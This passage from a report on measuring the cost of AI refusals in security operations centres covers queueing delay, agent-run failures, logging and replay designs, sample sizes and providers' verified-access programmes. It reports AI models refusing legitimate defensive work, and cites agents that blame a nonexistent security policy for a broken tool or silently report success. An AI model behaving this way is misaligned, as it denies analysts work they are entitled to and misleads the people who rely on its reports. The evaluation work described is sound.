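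Some SOCs do work close to the limit. *Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) modelled the first inspection of alerts at an operations centre run by the US Army Research Lab. In a normal hour, 1,919 alerts arrived and the staff could inspect 1,920. If these rates never varied, an alert would wait about half an hour on average, and a slowdown of just 0.1% would leave the staff permanently behind. In *How to Measure SOC Efficiency and Performance (Lessons from the Frontlines)* (2025), Brigida, who directs SOC operations at the security company Expel, reports from experience that work takes longer and decisions get much worse once a team passes about 70% of its capacity. The article gives no data for this, and in the simple queue, delay grows steadily faster as the workload rises, with no threshold at 70%.

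The 4.3-hour figure is based on a model in which alerts arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and one analyst takes them in order of arrival, with every alert waiting its turn. Handling times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are very long. Treating the refusal as a fixed five-minute addition, instead of stretching the whole distribution of handling times, lowers the result to about 4.1 hours.

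Real SOCs depart from these assumptions in both directions:

- **Bursts.** *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) attributes overload to the timing of alerts more than to what they contain. A standard approximation, Kingman's formula, gives an idea of the effect. If the gaps between alerts become twice as variable, the average wait at 90% workload rises from 54 minutes to 135, before any refusals.
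- **Priorities.** A SOC that handles serious alerts first protects them from most of the delay and shifts it to the others. If refusals fall mainly on serious alerts, however, the long jobs go to the front of the queue and hold up everything behind them.
- **Extra staff.** With several analysts sharing a queue, one slow case blocks fewer alerts. The Army Research Lab's centre could also call in up to ten additional analysts in any hour.
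- **Skipped alerts.** Analysts with a four-hour backlog may start closing alerts unread. The queue then looks healthy, and the harm appears in missed detections instead, although the evidence that heavy workload causes misses is still thin.
- **Short episodes.** At 97.5% workload, the simple queue takes weeks to settle at its average. A single bad night of refusals would lengthen the queue, but not to 4.3 hours per alert.

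The 4.3 hours should therefore not be read as a forecast, but the example does show that added minutes mean little without the workload at the time. A SOC should report both, and preferably simulate its own queue using its records of when alerts arrived and how long they took to handle.

### Refusals in an agent's run

A refusal at any step can derail an agent's run, and the formula for sessions also gives the chance that a run meets one. With a 2% chance of refusal per step and independent steps, the chance for a 30-step run is

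1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45.

If each step independently has a 2% chance of being refused, a 10-step run has an 18% chance of at least one refusal and a 100-step run has an 87% chance. The effect on the run depends mostly on whether the agent can recover. If the agent stops at its first refusal, as Kassianik and colleagues' agents did when the test software detected one, 45% of 30-step runs end early. If a fallback rescues 95% of refusals, only 0.1% of steps still fail, and about 3% of 30-step runs contain a failed step.

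As with sessions, refusals in real runs are likely to cluster. Campbell and colleagues compared each student's request with the ten most similar ones. Among the neighbours of refused requests, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% among the neighbours of answered ones. An agent working through a single piece of malware sends many similar requests. Suppose the model refuses 20% of steps in the 10% of runs that involve malware, and none in the other runs. The average is still 2% per step, but only 10% of runs include a refusal instead of 45%. Those runs average six refusals each, so a fallback may well have to handle all six rather than just the first.

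Repeated refusals can also make one problem look like many. In an example from *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a model with extra security training had to find a quarterly report in a folder. It refused at the first step, repeated the same refusal at each retry through the tenth step, and ran out of time. Counting by step gives ten refusals, while counting by run gives one failed task.

Measuring the refusal rate per run directly is safer than calculating it from the rate per step. *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find flaws in mobile apps, does this. Among runs with a surviving transcript, the provider refused requests in 24 of 96 with Opus 4.8 (25.0%) and 42 of 99 with Opus 5 (42.4%). The method can be applied to defensive work, but these rates can't, because looking for flaws is much closer to an attack than most SOC work is. The benchmark records refusals as a note beside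 the score, which depends only on whether the agent triggered the flaw.

For a SOC, every legitimate run should fall into one of three groups:

- A **completed run** reaches a correct, usable result without help. It may include refusals, as long as the agent recovered from them.
- A **run needing a human** stops and tells someone, who then has to finish the work or unblock it.
- A **silent failure** ends without a usable result and without telling anyone. The agent may report success, close the alert or simply time out.

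Each group's rate is its number of runs divided by the number of legitimate runs that started, so the three rates add up to 100%. *BioSecBench-Refusal* similarly uses one denominator for refusals by the model, blocks by the provider and runs that went ahead.

Suppose a SOC starts 1,000 runs, of which 450 hit a refusal. A fallback completes 400 of these, 40 need a human and 10 fail silently. If the other 550 runs succeed, the rates are 95% completed, 4% needing a human and 1% silent. At 15 minutes each, the runs needing a human take ten hours of staff time. The silent failures take no staff time until somebody discovers what the agents missed. Agents also fail silently for reasons unrelated to refusals, so the evaluator has to subtract the silent-failure rate found in comparable runs without refusals.

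Some apparent refusals are tool failures that the agent misreports. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) describes agents that receive an empty result from a broken tool and then tell the user that a nonexistent privacy or security policy prevents an answer. If a log search fails and the agent replies that it isn't authorised to view the records, the SOC needs to repair the search. An evaluator who blamed the model's safeguards would overstate the cost of over-refusal and leave the tool broken.

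Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and fallback replies separately and to raise an alarm when the two counts diverge. The gap is a useful estimate of unrecovered refusals, but it can be too low because the fallback count also includes replies to later requests that go straight to the fallback model. For example, if there are 100 refusals and the fallback model answers 60 of them, then answers 40 later requests that nobody refused, both counts are 100. The gap is zero even though 40 refusals got no fallback reply. Matching each refusal to the reply for the same request avoids this error.

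### From delay to damage

How much damage an extra half-hour before containment does depends on when the delay falls. Casoria and colleagues cite a CrowdStrike finding that attackers in 2024 had an average breakout time, the time they take to move from the first machine to another, of 48 minutes. If an attacker moves at exactly 48 minutes, delaying containment from minute 10 to minute 40 changes little, but delaying it from minute 30 to minute 60 leaves the team with two machines to clean instead of one. If the attacker already has the whole network, another half-hour may matter less.

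Shah and colleagues use a similar cost curve in their model. A backlog has no cost until alerts wait an hour on average. The cost then rises linearly to its maximum at four hours, a delay the lab considered unacceptable. This is a sensible way to turn a team's requirements into a score, but the two limits reflect the lab's tolerance for delay and don't measure what attackers do in that time.

Estimating the dollar cost of missed detections is harder still. The invented SOC has about 0.6 added misses a year. Multiplying that by $10.22 million, which Casoria and colleagues use as the average cost of a breach in the US, gives $6.1 million a year. That is far more than the roughly $13,000 of analyst time, but both numbers behind it are very uncertain. The rate of added misses comes from invented inputs here, and in a real SOC it would come from a handful of cases. The average cost of a breach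 describes serious incidents, whereas a SOC may catch a missed attack the next day at little cost. Averages also vary by year and country. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* cites $4.88 million from IBM's 2024 report, less than half as much.

A range shows the uncertainty better than a single estimate. Suppose the SOC thinks refusals cause between 0.1 and 1 added misses a year, and that a miss costs between $20,000 and $10.22 million. The annual damage is then between $2,000 and about $10 million. That range is too wide to justify a precise budget, but it shows that the uncertainty about missed attacks matters far more than whether a refusal wastes 15 minutes or 20. Casoria and colleagues similarly find that, in a fully automated SOC using their most accurate model, one additional breach about every seven years would cancel all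 the savings.

The extremes of such a range assume that everything goes well or badly at once. Casoria and colleagues instead draw each input at random from a plausible range 10,000 times and report the spread of results. A SOC could do the same and publish the range that contains the middle 80% of results. But they give every input the same relative uncertainty, which wouldn't suit a SOC. A team may know an analyst's hourly cost to within a few per cent, while its estimate of the damage from a missed attack could be off by a factor of a hundred.

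For a single incident, a few scenarios are easier to defend than a simulation. If a refusal added 30 minutes to the response, the lowest-cost scenario might be that the attacker did nothing in that time, the middle one that the team had to rebuild a second server, and the highest that the attacker copied a customer database. Investigators can often use the logs to rule out one or two of these.

### What a SOC could report

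A SOC doesn't need all seven measures every month. For instance, it only needs to retest quality loss after fallback when the first model or the fallback changes. The following set is small enough for a SOC to maintain.

| What to report | In what form | How often |
|---|---|---|
| **False refusal rate** | By task type and severity, with the number of requests | Monthly |
| **Recovery** | Median recovery time and that of the slowest tenth, next to the share of tasks abandoned | Monthly |
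| **Added analyst minutes** | In total and per 1,000 legitimate requests, with the team's workload | Monthly |
| **Agent runs** | Shares completed, needing a human and failing silently | Monthly, with silent failures estimated from a checked sample |
| **Added time to contain** | A low and a high estimate for each incident with a refusal | After each incident |
| **Added missed detections** | A range, from exercises with injected attacks | Once or twice a year |

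The invented SOC would report 284 added minutes per 1,000 requests and list malware analysis separately at 3,300. It would also have to report the number of requests, because a refusal rate also falls when analysts stop asking the model about malware. Brigida warns that any metric changes people's behaviour once it becomes a target.

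## How would an evaluator run the measurement?

An evaluator can log refusals as analysts work, replay closed incidents through a model, or run a controlled trial in which only some analysts encounter refusals.

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| **Live log** | How often refusals interrupt a SOC's work, and what analysts do next | What would have happened without the refusal, or what analysts never asked |
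| **Replay of closed incidents** | Which legitimate tasks a model refuses, and which findings the SOC loses as a result | How long people take to recover |
| **Controlled trial** | How much time refusals add, and whether they change analysts' conclusions | How often refusals happen in ordinary work |

The designs work best together. A log shows which tasks analysts bring to a model, a replay finds the ones that safeguards block, and a trial measures how long people need to get past those blocks. A SOC can start logging almost immediately, while a trial with working analysts can easily take months.

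### Logging refusals in live work

The log needs one row per task, including tasks that analysts did without a model. Each row should give the date, model version and account type.

| Field | What to record | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| **Task** | The type of work, with a case number | Ticketing system |
| **Severity** | The alert's level before anyone knew the answer | Ticketing system |
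| **Form of refusal** | Classifier block, refusal by the model, fallback or degraded answer | Software for blocks and fallbacks, a human grader for the rest |
| **Recovery path** | The path that ended the task | The analyst, with one click |
| **Minutes** | Working time, without interruptions | A timer that the analyst can pause |
| **Outcome** | The verdict, the cause and the time of containment | Ticketing system, checked again some weeks later |

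Routine data cleaning can remove the events the log is meant to capture. For *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) collected 3,122 queries from analysts at the security company eSentire and removed 32 because the model couldn't give a meaningful response, for reasons such as missing input or an unsupported task. That was sensible for a study of what analysts ask, but an evaluator measuring refusals would need to keep those 32 and find out why each one failed.

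The conversation alone doesn't show how much work the analyst did elsewhere. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, researchers at a university SOC compared an AI assistant's full transcripts with the reports that analysts filed for 108 real tickets. On 12 tickets, the assistant's tools had found nothing, and the analysts filled in the missing details about the device, user or malicious data by hand. Analysts sent follow-up messages to correct or steer the assistant on only 17 tickets, and usually either kept its draft nearly whole or wrote their own report. An evaluator who relied on complaints to find degraded answers would probably miss most of them.

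Time is the hardest field to record well. The university researchers measured from when an analyst loaded a ticket to when the analyst closed it, which included time spent on other alerts and time after shifts ended. The results ranged from 2.2 minutes to about five days, with a median of 11.5 minutes. For tickets done by hand, no system recorded when an analyst started, so the researchers relied on the analysts' own estimates.

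Even a perfect log can't record how long a refused task would have taken if the model had answered. Suppose refused malware tasks take 80 minutes on average and answered ones take 30. Some of the 50-minute gap comes from the refusals, but some is probably there because models refuse the more dangerous samples, which take longer anyway. Comparing tasks of the same type and severity reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

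### Requests that analysts never send

A log also omits the questions that analysts have learned not to ask. The research organisation METR (2026) had a similar problem when it measured how much AI speeds up software developers. Its 57 developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The missing tasks were likely those where AI helped most, so METR concluded that its results probably understated the speed-up.

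An analyst who expects a refusal has a similar reason to keep a task out of the log. The earlier team cut its malware questions from 100 a month to 20 easy ones, which lowered its refusal rate from 30% to 5%. Suppose the team did the other 80 tasks by hand, and an evaluator later sends those 80 questions to the same model. If the model refuses 29 and answers 51, adding the one refusal in the log gives a refusal rate of 30% for all 100 tasks, not the logged 5%. The evaluator also learns that the team did 51 tasks by hand out of habit when the model would have answered them.

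To find tasks that analysts didn't bring to a model because they expected a refusal, the evaluator can draw a random sample of closed cases in which nobody used a model and ask the analysts why, preferably within a day or two. "I thought it would refuse" should be a separate answer from "I didn't need it" and "the data was too sensitive". The evaluator can then include the questions analysts didn't ask in the replay.

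### Replaying closed incidents

In a replay, the evaluator gives a model the material that analysts had during a past incident. Because the investigation is over, the evaluator already knows most of the answers.

1. **Select the incidents.** Draw them at random within each type, such as malware and phishing, and include cases in which nobody used a model. Keep the original logs, scripts and malicious files, because a written summary may not trigger a filter.
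2. **Fix the tasks.** Stop each case at a point where an analyst needed help, and remove anything the team learned later. Include the earlier conversation, since attack material builds up over an investigation.
3. **Fix the correct findings.** Have two investigators list what a useful answer must contain before any model sees the task. For the web server script, the list might be the address it contacts, the program it downloads and the file it overwrites.
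4. **Run one model twice.** Send every task to the same model version with default safeguards and with verified access. Keep the instructions, tools and time limits identical.
5. **Add two comparisons.** Give the same tasks to an open-weight model on the SOC's own machines, and to an analyst who has no AI help and didn't work on the case.
6. **Grade the answers.** Hide which model or person produced each one.

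The comparison in step 4 is already possible with some commercial models. Anthropic adjusts the safeguards on Opus 5.5 for organisations it has verified, and OpenAI gives vetted defenders fewer classifier-based refusals on GPT-5.5. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can also be compared, since they differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic's access programmes apply only to the workspaces an administrator chooses, so one organisation should be able to run both versions on the same day. Its default workspace might still have looser safeguards than an ordinary customer's if the provider takes the organisation's record into account. An evaluator could check this by repeating some tasks from an unverified account.

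Anthropic warns that users approved for verified access may still be blocked from legitimate work. The difference between the two runs therefore measures the harm that verified access removes, which may be less than the total harm from refusals.

The evaluator also has to decide what happens after the first refusal. If an agent is free to choose its own steps, the two runs soon diverge, and later requests are no longer comparable. Sending a fixed series of requests gives comparable refusal rates, but it can't show whether the agent would have found another route. It makes sense to use fixed requests to measure refusals and free runs to measure how many findings the agent reaches.

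### Why comparing two models isn't enough

If an evaluator skips verified access and instead compares a hosted model with an open-weight model that refuses less, the difference in ability between the two models can hide the harm from refusals. Suppose three set-ups attempt the same 100 tasks.

| Set-up | Refused | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A, default safeguards** | 10 | 81 |
| **Model A, verified access** | 0 | 89 |
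| **Open-weight model B** | 0 | 75 |

The two runs of model A show that it loses eight correct answers by refusing. Someone who compared only the first and last rows would miss this loss and conclude that refusals do no harm, because model A gets more tasks right than model B despite refusing ten. If model B were more capable than model A, the same comparison would exaggerate the harm.

OpenAI figures reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* show that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of sensitive requests by default and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, a form of verified access that removes extra guardrails from the same model. A separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95%. The requests concerned attack techniques such as building chains of exploits, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary SOC work. Removing the guardrails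 raised Sol's rate by only half a percentage point because the model itself still refuses such requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses less, but OpenAI says it also performs better on some security tasks, so the 93-point gap between it and Sol with Daybreak Blue can't all be counted as refusals.

The open-weight model is still useful as a recovery path. If it answers the tasks that model A refused, the SOC could have switched to it. The unaided analyst's work shows how long the tasks take by hand and whether anyone could reach the listed findings from the evidence provided.

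### A controlled trial with analysts

An evaluator could follow the design of a study that Kramer and colleagues at Google presented in 2025 at SOUPS, a conference on usable privacy and security. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, recruited 18 Google security analysts, and selected 50 closed incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten from each of five types. They chose older incidents so that a language model was unlikely to have helped with the original reports and participants were unlikely to remember the cases.

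| Part | What the analysts did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **I** | 15 analysts compared the original human summary with one by the model, in random order and without labels | They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%) |
| **II** | 15 analysts wrote summaries, about half from a blank page and half from the model's draft | Average time was 310 seconds from a blank page and 250 with a draft |
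| **III** | 13 analysts answered questions about working with drafts | Seven preferred to work with them and five preferred to work alone |
| **IV** | Two analysts who hadn't taken part before compared 75 edited drafts with the original summaries | They preferred the edited drafts in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%) |

The blank page in Part II is close to an immediate refusal, so the study gives a rough idea of how much time a refusal to draft a report would add. The 60-second difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.208). Participants had to read an unfamiliar incident before writing, and Kramer and colleagues couldn't separate reading time from writing time, so differences in reading time could easily have hidden a saving in writing time.

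The independent raters in Part IV were also much more positive than the people who wrote the summaries. In the survey, five writers thought drafts led to better summaries and five thought they led to worse ones. A trial of refusals should therefore have outsiders judge the results instead of asking participants whether a refusal harmed their work.

The trial would need harder tasks to measure the effect of refusals. Writing a summary took about three minutes and came after the investigation, when delays matter least. Participants should instead investigate the original artefacts, with a deadline and other alerts waiting. They should get a short briefing before the timer starts, so that reading the background doesn't count as time lost to a refusal.

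Suppose the replay yields 40 tasks that a model refuses with default safeguards but answers with verified access. The evaluator randomly assigns analysts to do each task with one or the other. Analysts who get a refusal can recover in any way they could on shift. Because assignment is random, the average difference in time and correct findings comes from the refusals and not from harder cases. A third group without any model would show whether being refused is worse than never having asked.

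These results would apply only to tasks that the model refuses. To estimate a SOC's monthly cost, the evaluator would multiply the results by the number of such refusals in the log, after correcting that number for requests that analysts never sent.

Chowdhury and Tanvir designed a different analyst study for their work on confidence scores, but didn't run it because of limits on resources and ethics approval. They planned to recruit 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners. Each participant would judge the same alerts with three different displays, in an order that varied between participants to balance the effects of practice and tiredness. The researchers would record each decision to escalate or close an alert, the time it took and the correct answer, and would count a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

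Varying the order and recording the correct answers are both worth copying. But repeating the same alerts would invalidate a trial of refusals, because an analyst who has read a model's explanation of a script will remember it when the model later refuses to explain that script, even if the alerts are in a different order. Each participant should see each incident only once, with different participants seeing it under different conditions. The plan's two possible decisions, escalate and close, also don't show what the analyst understood about the attack.

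Participants should not choose their own tasks, given METR's experience. The evaluator must also keep unfinished tasks in the results, because leaving them out of a SOC trial would remove the people whom refusals had hindered most. One of METR's developers completed none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI.

### Grading the replies

Software can identify most classifier blocks from the stop reason, and Anthropic's API often adds a category such as "cyber". The model's own refusals are ordinary text, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* notes, so someone has to read them. Phrase matching is a poor substitute for reading them, as the errors in the student competition data showed.

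Testing software can also hide refusals by scoring them as failures. The UK AI Security Institute's tool Inspect normally gives both a zero. Inspect has a setting that reports refusals as errors, but used alone, it stops the whole test at the first refusal. If another model does the grading, it may also refuse, because it has to read the same malware.

The evaluator would have people label a random sample of the replies that the software flagged as refusals and another of the replies that it didn't. The evaluator needs the second sample to find refusals that the software missed. If the software flags 100 of 1,000 replies and people check 100 from each group, each checked reply in the unflagged group represents nine, so the evaluator has to give it nine times the weight of a flagged reply when calculating a rate.

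Two people should label each reply independently, after practising on a small set. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, two researchers labelled 30 tickets, settled their differences and refined their definitions. They then labelled the other 78 separately and agreed on 99.2% of 2,340 yes-or-no decisions, with a kappa of 0.965. Graders of refusals will probably agree less often, because it is easier to see whether an analyst reused a screenshot than whether an answer lacks a necessary detail.

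The list of correct findings makes degraded answers easier to detect. A reply that names the script's address and downloaded program but not the overwritten file has two of the three findings. A safeguard might have degraded the answer, or the model might have missed the file. If the same model names the file in five out of five attempts with verified access and in none with default safeguards, the safeguard is the likely cause. If the model doesn't name it under either set-up, the cause could be lack of ability or caution learned in training, which verified access may not affect.

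### How many requests are enough?

Suppose an evaluator wants to distinguish a 12% refusal rate from an 8% rate. A common standard is 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With the usual 5% limit on false findings, the number needed in each arm (each of the two groups) is

requests per arm = 7.85 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

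where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. This gives 7.85 × (0.1056 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0016, or about 880.

The formula assumes that every request is independent, but refusals tend to cluster within incidents. The evaluator should therefore multiply the result by

1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the number of requests per incident and r measures how alike their outcomes are. It is 0 if requests from one incident are no more alike than any others, and 1 if the model always treats them the same way. With 20 requests per incident:

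| Similarity within an incident (r) | Multiplier | Requests per arm | Incidents per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.0 | 880 | 44 |
| **0.1** | 2.9 | 2,550 | 128 |
| **0.3** | 6.7 | 5,900 | 295 |

An evaluator can estimate r from a small pilot. Requests from the same person may also be alike, and a few people can account for much of a log. In the study by Singh and colleagues, one of the 45 analysts sent about 600 of the 3,090 queries.

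These numbers apply to a comparison between two separate sets of requests, such as two months of logs. A replay needs fewer requests because it sends the same ones to both arms. Suppose the model refuses 6% of requests in both arms, another 6% only with default safeguards, and 2% only with verified access, perhaps because its replies vary by chance. The refusal rates are again 12% and 8%, but about 390 requests would be enough before any adjustment for incidents.

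Repeating requests helps measure that chance variation, but it can't replace new requests. Sending 176 requests five times produces 880 replies that still cover only 176 requests. Automatic fallback can also spoil the repeats, because a conversation resent within about an hour on Anthropic's API may reach only the fallback model. It is safer to turn fallback off when measuring refusals and test the fallback model separately.

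A trial can detect a large delay with few tasks. If refusals add 30 minutes on average and times have a standard deviation of 40 minutes, 28 tasks per arm give 80% power. With 18 analysts, as in the Google study, four tasks each would provide 36 per arm, which leaves some room for correlation between results from the same analyst. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a 58-person controlled study of language models in security decisions, so a trial of this size is realistic.

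Small delays and missed attacks take far more data to measure. If drafts really save 60 seconds, Kramer and colleagues would have needed roughly 700 summaries instead of 142 to detect the saving reliably. To show that refusals raise the share of missed attacks from 10% to 20%, a trial would need almost 200 tasks per arm, all involving real attacks. Most trials will therefore measure delay much better than missed attacks.

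### When the safeguards change during the study

Providers can change their safeguards or fallback models during an evaluation. For example, biology requests that Fable 5 blocked went to Opus 4.8 at launch, but Anthropic later changed the fallback to Opus 5. An evaluator who ran all the default tests in June and all the verified tests in August could mistake the effect of a July update for an effect of verified access.

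In a replay, the evaluator should send each request to both arms on the same day, in random order. Where the provider allows it, the evaluator should also specify a fallback model rather than accept whichever one the provider currently recommends. Repeating a fixed set of about 100 requests every week would reveal large changes, such as a jump from 2 refusals to 15, but a rise from 2 to 4 could be chance.

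A long-running log will span updates to the assistant, so the evaluator should report results separately for the periods before and after each one. Changes to the SOC's own tools can also alter the refusal rate, even if the safeguards stay the same, because analysts may start making new kinds of requests. At the university SOC, analysts used the AI assistant on 1.4% of tickets in its first four weeks. Use began to rise after the researchers added screenshots of the evidence, and reached 47.9% in the final four weeks.

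### Keeping incident data confidential

Real incident files contain customers' names, internal addresses and sometimes working passwords. Kramer and colleagues used Google's model with logging turned off, and ruled out models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic because the material was too sensitive. The researchers never saw the raw incident details. eSentire's analysts weren't allowed to give their model confidential data, so their queries may have lacked some of the material most likely to cause refusals.

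A replay with a hosted model sends case material outside the SOC, and verified access can require looser privacy terms. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the application form for verification, stated in April 2026 that organisations with zero data retention (an agreement that the provider won't store their data) weren't eligible. The programming tool Cursor turns off its Privacy Mode for any model used without cyber safeguards, according to Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*. The article *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A SOC with strict privacy terms in its contracts might be unable to run the verified half of the replay on its real cases.

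Removing sensitive details can help, provided that the malicious content stays intact. The evaluator can replace each customer name, address and password with its own invented substitute and use that substitute throughout the case, so that the model can still follow the attacker from machine to machine. The SOC should revoke any exposed passwords before sending the file, in case the replacement misses one. As a check, the evaluator can test the model on the original and edited versions of a few incidents that the SOC has permission to share in full. If the model refuses both versions equally often, the editing probably hasn't distorted the results.

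An outsourced SOC should get its customers' permission first, because the incidents are theirs. It can usually publish the task types, grading rules and counts without the case files. The university researchers similarly published their definitions and totals but withheld the transcripts and the assistant's code, which would have shown attackers what the SOC couldn't detect.

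## How much of the cost do verified access and fallback models remove?

Verified access can prevent some refusals, and a fallback model can shorten the delay caused by those that remain. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes figures on how much time its access programme saves a SOC. A fallback model is easier to assess because a SOC can test it on its own cases.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

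According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on the company's ordinary models "block most cyber work". The programme loosens those safeguards for people Anthropic has vetted, and has had three tiers since October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work covered** | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
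| **Who can apply** | Organisations and individuals | In-house red teams and testing firms | Organisations with authority to test such systems |
| **Approved users** | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks, but running late | None |

Most SOCs need only Defense Access. Applicants verify their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they meet security requirements. Those requirements tighten on 15 December 2026, when Anthropic stops accepting API keys for this tier. A SOC whose agent still uses a key could lose access that day and start getting refusals again.

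Some activities stay off limits in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and anything with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked from work their tier allows.

The maximum reduction in refusals from Defense Access depends on why the model refuses. In the earlier example of 170 legitimate requests, nine of the 23 refusals were policy blocks. If all nine concerned penetration testing, which Defense Access doesn't cover, approval could remove at most the other 14, lowering the refusal rate from 13.5% to 5.3%.

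An outsourced SOC has to wait longer, because it needs a second approval to work on customers' systems and can't apply for it until it has the first. That review should take about another week. Once approved, the SOC may give customers only finished work that its staff have reviewed.

After approval, most business accounts also need an administrator to assign access to the right people. In the two higher tiers on Anthropic's API platform, exceeding the user limit suspends access for everyone until the number of users comes down. A company that added ten outside responders to a nearly full red-team workspace during an attack could therefore cut off the whole team.

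### Applying during an attack

Anthropic's target time for a decision on verified access has changed twice in five months. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* listed two business days in July, and Anthropic's October instructions listed seven. By early December, the target was back to two days for Defense Access. Anthropic doesn't publish how long decisions actually take.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, finds it baffling that Hugging Face apparently relied on the ordinary commercial version of Claude when it could have applied for an exemption. That is a fair criticism of the company's preparation, but approval might not have solved the problem. In July the exemption programme covered only Opus and Sonnet models, so the blocks on Fable would have remained. Applying after the attack began would have helped even less. If Hugging Face had applied on Monday 13 July,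 when the attacker was last active, a decision within the two-day target would have come by Wednesday, the day before the company published its findings.

Another risk is that a legitimate SOC does everything right and is still rejected. In July, Anthropic expected "to occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and it considers the legal environment in which an applicant works.

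Some people who need the programme may not realise it until a block interrupts them. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the security blogger van de Meer (2026) describes how Opus 5.5's safeguards stopped a programming session that involved nothing obviously offensive, and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over. Van de Meer, who had met the same problem several times while tracing a bug in the FreeBSD operating system, applied to the programme that day with an identity document, a description of the work, and links to a blog and public profiles. Van de Meer still supports the restriction.

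### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue, the tier that OpenCode's team reportedly referred to, covers defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Individuals can apply for it if they have a paid plan and a physical security key. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and exploit development, and only organisations can apply for it. OpenAI lists no user limit for either tier.

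Blue has a serious limitation for a SOC that wants the newest models.

| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna** | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| **GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol, Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra** | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| **GPT-5.6 Cyber** | No access | Fewer refusals |

A team with Blue that upgrades from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol goes back to standard safeguards, even though its approval hasn't changed. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to teams with Blue.

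Organisations go through business verification and an eligibility review, then have to turn on Daybreak access themselves. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, changes take up to about 15 minutes to apply to an API project and about 10 minutes to a workspace. Analysts who use the coding tool Codex through ChatGPT must also switch Daybreak on before they send a request. An evaluator who counted requests sent with the switch off would underestimate how well Daybreak works.

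Outsourced SOCs have a bigger problem, because OpenAI restricts Daybreak to a company's own internal security work. It directs companies with customer-facing security work to a separate partner programme.

OpenAI gives no target time for approval. It once removed Blue from some individual accounts because of an error in its verification process, and told those users to apply again without guaranteeing approval. In August, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification. It now lets some applicants try again, though its support staff still can't overturn a decision. Individuals who lose their sign-in methods face a 48-hour wait even with a valid recovery key, so a responder should keep a spare security key.

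The half-point gain that the programme produced on attack techniques with GPT-5.6 Sol is almost useless for estimating the programme's value to a security operations centre (SOC). OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* lists incident response and investigations among the tasks that Blue helps with. Blue could help much more with those tasks than with attack techniques, because a filter may be the only obstacle, but OpenAI has published no test of Blue on them.

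### Security products and less restricted models

A SOC may get some of the same help from a security product. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run the model in the background and give the customer only a specific result, such as an alert or a suggested patch. Anthropic considers this safer because the customer can't steer the model towards an attack. The same restriction makes these products a poor substitute for a general model during an investigation. A tool that ranks alerts won't help an analyst who needs to know which file a script overwrote, unless its maker planned for that question.

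Choosing a model with less restrictive safeguards may help more than applying for verified access. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected Opus 5's filters to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Thezvi notes that on the FrontierBench benchmark, filter triggers fell from 42% with Fable 5 to 5% with Opus 5. Neither figure measures SOC work, and some of the drop comes from Anthropic's decision to let Opus 5 search source code for flaws. A SOC could run the same test tasks on both models in an afternoon, and might find that Opus 5 completes more of them despite being slightly weaker.

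### Three figures that providers should publish

To measure how much approval reduces refusals, providers should send the same legitimate requests through an ordinary account and an approved one, then report both refusal rates by type of task. They should check that the approved account's access is switched on, and count the model's own refusals as well as classifier blocks.

Providers should give the median time to approval and the time within which 90% of applicants get an answer, because an average would hide the applicants who wait longest. They should measure from the application to the first request that works with the new access, since a two-day decision isn't much use if setup takes another week.

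The share of eligible applicants who are declined is harder to measure, because a provider that knew an applicant was eligible would presumably have approved the application. Counting successful appeals would miss eligible applicants who gave up. A better method is to have independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of rejections.

Suppose a provider approves 800 of 1,000 applicants, all of them eligible, and declines 200. Reviewers re-examine 50 of the rejections and find that 10 should have been approvals. Applied to all 200, that gives about 40 mistaken rejections:

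share of eligible applicants declined = 40 ÷ (800 + 40) ≈ 4.8%.

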